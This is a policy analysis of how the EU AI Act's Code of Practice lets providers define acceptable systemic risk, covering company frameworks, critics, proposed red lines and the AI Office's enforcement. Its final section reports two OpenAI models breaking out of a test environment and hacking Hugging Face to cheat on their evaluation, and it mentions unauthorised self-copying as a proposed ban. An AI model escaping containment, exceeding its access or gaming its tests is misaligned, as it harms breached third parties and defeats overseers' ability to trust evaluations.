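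| Further reduction of an acceptable risk | "Appropriately" mitigate it | Consider whether it needs more mitigation | No separate step |
| Benefits | Encouraged as a consideration in release and mitigation decisions | Absent from the reasons for release | Mentioned in a recital on targeted mitigation |

In the final text, neither Commitment 4 nor Measure 7.2 mentions benefits. The glossary does not define them, and the appendices do not list them as something to weigh against a risk. The most relevant passage is recital (f), where Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce a risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. If two filters would both make the risk acceptable, this gives a provider a reason to prefer one that blocks pathogen design over one that blocks all of virology. The recital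 does not say that a provider may accept more biological risk because the model is good at medicine.

The recital on precaution supports more caution, particularly where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. Under another recital, signatories should interpret the whole chapter in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code's general objectives include support for innovation, but alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

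Some benefits can legitimately affect the result because they reduce the risk itself. The appendices list the balance between attack and defence as a factor in systemic risk. If a model helps hospitals repair security flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, it lowers the expected damage from cyberattacks, and the signatory can include that reduction in its risk estimate. Faster drug discovery does not reduce cyber risk, so it does not belong in that estimate.

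The best reading is therefore that a provider may not use unrelated benefits to excuse a risk that fails its criteria. The text leaves more room to consider benefits earlier, when the provider writes those criteria. People accept risks from cars and surgery partly because both are useful, and a provider could argue that an "acceptable" level of AI risk should reflect usefulness too. The Code does not expressly forbid this argument, but the provider would have to make it in its Framework, and the AI Office could answer that the Code's purpose is to mitigate risk.

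### Proportionate effort and remaining risk

The Code uses proportionality mainly to decide how much work a provider must do, rather than to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Under recital (c), assessment, mitigation, the level of scrutiny and the detail in documents should all be proportionate to the risks. For example, a provider need not repeat a month of biological tests for a slightly altered model if the earlier results still apply.

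The amount of testing is also the subject of *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a paper in *Science* co-authored by the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. The paper examines how regulators can obtain meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers, and proposes that scientific methods could help strike that balance. If a cheap test reliably shows that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, a far more expensive one may add too little information to justify its cost.

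That reasoning does not determine how much risk may remain. If a proportionate test reveals an intolerable danger, the provider cannot argue that the danger is acceptable because the test was proportionate. Recital (c) links mitigation to risk only in the sense that greater risks call for stronger measures. The third draft came closer to mixing proportionality with acceptability, because it described the acceptance test as a way to ensure "proportionality" between a model's risks and their mitigations. The final version of Commitment 4 omits that phrase.

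*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* cites case law that may matter if a provider and the AI Office disagree. In *TU München* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must have a power of appraisal in procedures that involve complex technical evaluations. A court might therefore hesitate to replace the Office's technical judgement with its own.

### How companies draw the line

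Two signatories' frameworks from 2025 show how much the criteria can vary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two main levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk before it deploys the model. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well.

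Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels, much like a safety margin. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a case that its safeguards are adequate, and an internal governance body reviews the case before release.

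Under both frameworks, a model with a dangerous capability can still be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough for that capability. The company judges whether they are. Neither framework gives a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Google DeepMind added a capability level for manipulation in September 2025, while OpenAI had left persuasion out of its framework's tracked risks that April, three months before the final Code made tiers for harmful manipulation compulsory. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included keeping its own safeguards more protective. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory could use such a clause only if it still showed that its own model's risks were acceptable. Signatories must reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the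 market, so thresholds from 2025 may since have changed.

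## The dispute over who should define acceptable risk

The Code lets each signatory decide what "acceptable" means, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind can set different limits. Supporters of this approach think nobody else is yet in a position to decide. Critics reply that a company with a product to sell should not make that decision, and some want to take certain decisions away from companies altogether.

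### Should providers set the standard?

Supporters mostly compare the Code with what companies did before it. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, argues that companies used to have far more freedom to decide how to respond to a dangerous capability around the time of release, when they had a finished model and a launch date to protect. Under the Code, they must set risk tiers beforehand, estimate the probability and severity of harm, justify their decision in writing, and stop if the risk is unacceptable. Papadatos adds that in July 2025 no company's own framework fully covered the four specified risks. For example, Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

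Setting criteria in advance helps only if they are hard to change later. A signatory may amend its Framework, so a company whose new model is about to cross a tier could redefine the tier. But it would have to explain the change in a document sent to the AI Office, so it would be hard to lower a standard quietly.

One objection is that companies' results cannot be compared. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. They use different methods, reporting formats and baselines (what people can do without the model). Suppose one company finds that novices complete 30% of a laboratory procedure with its model and 20% with a search engine, while another reports 30% with its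 model and 5% with only a textbook. The first model appears to add 10 percentage points and the second 25, but the choice of baseline may account for the whole difference.

GovAI also found that tests concentrate on the version of a model that the general public uses and cover trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes can change a model's risk profile, for example by giving vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. The report's nine recommendations include a standard format for stating how much a model helps with biological tasks, and a named response for each capability threshold. Both would make it easier for the AI Office to notice when one company accepts a risk that another rejects, though each company would still decide whether its own risks are acceptable.

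Some choices that look purely technical affect the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task and chose not to. This is the cautious choice, but it can change which tier a model falls into. If a model solves 84 of 200 hacking tasks and refuses another 20, it scores 52% if refusals count as successes and 42% if they don't, so only the first method would put it above a 50% threshold. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that companies state their decision and reasons at each one. She does not want the Office to dictate the answers, because she considers fixed safety standards too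 ambitious for a technology that changes this fast.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that the Act never resolved what systemic risk is and in effect left the question to the companies that create the risk. He expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests over diffuse ones, such as harm to democracy. But one of his own examples supports flexibility. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to try to protect stocks by letting small fish escape, and scientists later questioned whether catching the large ones instead was wise. If lawmakers had written a capability limit into the Act in 2024, it could have become outdated too.

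Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt raise a problem of legitimacy, arguing that the Act conflates the acceptability of a risk with the trustworthiness of the technology. An expert may find a risk acceptable, but people have reason to trust that finding only if they can also trust the institutions behind it. Their article predates the Code and concerns the Act as a whole, but the argument is stronger when the expert works for the developer. A written justification to the AI Office partly addresses this concern, though the public, which bears the risk, still has no say in the criteria.

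Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority instead set an acceptable probability of failure, and that statistical tests then establish whether a system stays below it. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Papadatos also wants future rules to move towards explicit thresholds of this kind, and notes that one failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

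Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. An engineer would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of components, but no comparable data exist for the steps between a chatbot's answer and a pandemic. Levy and Perl's own method measures how often random disturbances to the input cause an error. This suits the automatic braking system they test it on, but it doesn't measure the risk from a terrorist who deliberately searches for the one prompt that works.

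A regulator's limit for catastrophic misuse would therefore also rest largely on judgement, but it would apply equally to every company and would not come from the firm whose launch depends on it. The supporters' case is best understood as an argument for letting providers set the standard for now, while evaluators develop measures that a regulator could use.

Industry also complains about vagueness. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler than earlier drafts and a chance for legal certainty, but called its assessment duties very extensive and vaguely worded. A company that writes its own criteria cannot be sure the AI Office will accept them. Businesses and critics both have reasons to want clearer criteria, though they would probably disagree about how strict those should be.

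Critics also distrust how the Code came about. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the result could merely legitimise what companies already did. But the duty to stop and the requirement to cover all four specified risks go beyond existing practice.

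### Which risks must providers judge?

A strict standard for acceptable risk does little about risks that companies don't have to assess. In March 2025, the third draft of the Code moved child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". Seven of the MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights also protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*.

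The drafters had argued that these risks arise mainly in finished AI systems, and that other laws already deal with them. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office, explains why those laws leave gaps. Many applications built on a general-purpose model fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so its main safeguards for rights do not apply to them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot retrain the model to remove a bias.

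The drafters' other argument was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, examine what that phrase could mean. If it covered only new categories of risk, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help hackers. If it covered risks from any capability that advanced models have, ordinary text generation would count, and large-scale discrimination could qualify as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would prefer that broader result, but they conclude that the law supports a middle reading, in which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Under that reading, a new model that discriminates as badly as its predecessors would pose no systemic risk of discrimination, even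 if the discrimination were severe.

On that reading, the dispute depends partly on evidence. CDT cites research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English, even though they processed the dialect better. If that pattern holds for today's models, discrimination would meet the legal test.

The final Code is a compromise. Fundamental rights are again among the types of risk that every signatory must consider, with examples including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But none of these is a specified risk, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will examine them closely. The Commission, however, seems to regard rights as part of the duty. In July 2026, when it announced the start of enforcement, it listed threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address,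 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Grok scandal of early 2026 confirmed part of the groups' warning. xAI, which makes Grok, had signed the Safety and Security chapter, but Grok still produced the sexualised images. Because much less advanced image generators can produce such images, a provider could argue that the risk was not "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Lawmakers responded to the scandal by adding bans to Article 5, but no comparable ban covers biased general-purpose chatbots.

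Industry wanted a shorter compulsory list of risks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the drafters to make harmful manipulation an optional item. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025 (Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)). Microsoft argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a finished system works, which makes it hard to measure in a model, and that Article 5 already bans it.

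The point about measurement is reasonable, but Article 5 is a poor substitute. It applies to systems, and only where a distorted decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A model that helps a government run thousands of fake personas might shift public opinion without harming any single reader in a way that an authority could prove. The drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list, which is hard to reconcile with their treatment of discrimination, because the argument that a risk arises mainly in finished systems applies about equally to both.

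Microsoft also asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, since the Act's preamble allows internal or external testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lobbied in Berlin for the Code to require checks by qualified and independent third parties, according to its 2025 entry in the same lobby register. The final text requires external evaluation but allows exceptions, which is closer to the Institute's position.

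### Who signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms. Microsoft signed despite having lost the argument over manipulation. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second claim has some merit, because Article 55 does not contain the Code's rule that a company may "only proceed" if it has found the risks acceptable. But a duty to mitigate risk must require some level of safety, and a company that rejects the Code's method has to defend its own. Refusing to sign therefore probably increases legal uncertainty. GovAI notes that the Code also informs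 the Commission's assessment of what non-signatories do instead, so Meta may have gained more freedom over its method than over the standard it has to meet.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore accepted the test for acceptable risk, while it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

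### Should the EU ban some capabilities outright?

Some critics think that certain dangers should never be put to an acceptance test. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The suggested examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without authorisation. Supporters argue that some harms would be irreversible, and that a shared limit would be stronger than voluntary ones, which each company has an excuse to ignore if it fears that a rival will.

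An earlier proposal from an international group of scientists would also reverse the burden of proof. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they say developers should have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines. Under the Code, a company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable and reports its conclusion, and the AI Office has to identify any fault in it.

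A common objection to banning dangerous capabilities is that many of them are also useful. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help a criminal exploit them or help the hospital repair them, and a ban would prevent both. This objection works against a ban on hacking skill or biological knowledge, but it is much weaker against a ban on unauthorised self-copying, which has hardly any legitimate use.

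Measurement is a harder problem. An inspector can establish that a company has built a database of scraped faces, but a model's capabilities can only be found by testing, and the results depend on the testers' tools and effort. A ban on models that "can help a novice make a pathogen" would need a threshold, a test and an allowance for error, all of which are already part of the Code's procedure. The important difference is that someone other than the company would set the threshold. CDT had interpreted the unacceptable tier in the third draft as a red line, but each company would have decided where that line was.

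The case for banning a capability is strongest where safeguards are least reliable. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. For a model that only the developer can run, a ban has less advantage over a strictly enforced acceptance test.

In November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a position that both camps can quote. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI, but also endorse "a proportionate, risk-based approach". These are compatible if every system must be safe but the amount of testing and oversight depends on the danger. The advisers want faster progress for lower-risk uses and stronger safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous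 or hard to withdraw. This supports a firm duty to stop more than it supports a list of banned capabilities, and it leaves open how safe a system must be. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

### Can the AI Office check a provider's finding?

Letting companies set the standard is easier to defend if a regulator can catch a bad judgement. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright,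 according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. It does not appear to have publicly rejected any company's finding that its risks are acceptable.

An information request produces only the company's own account. To require a company to mitigate a systemic risk, the Office must first evaluate the model itself, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size could examine a few models thoroughly but could hardly repeat every test behind every Model Report, particularly when some reports arrive on the day of release.

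In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Accounts differ on how the EU found out, though in both the information came from OpenAI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

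Independent testing outside the EU regime also depends on companies' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later committed to hosting outside evaluators. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would make access less dependent on companies' goodwill.
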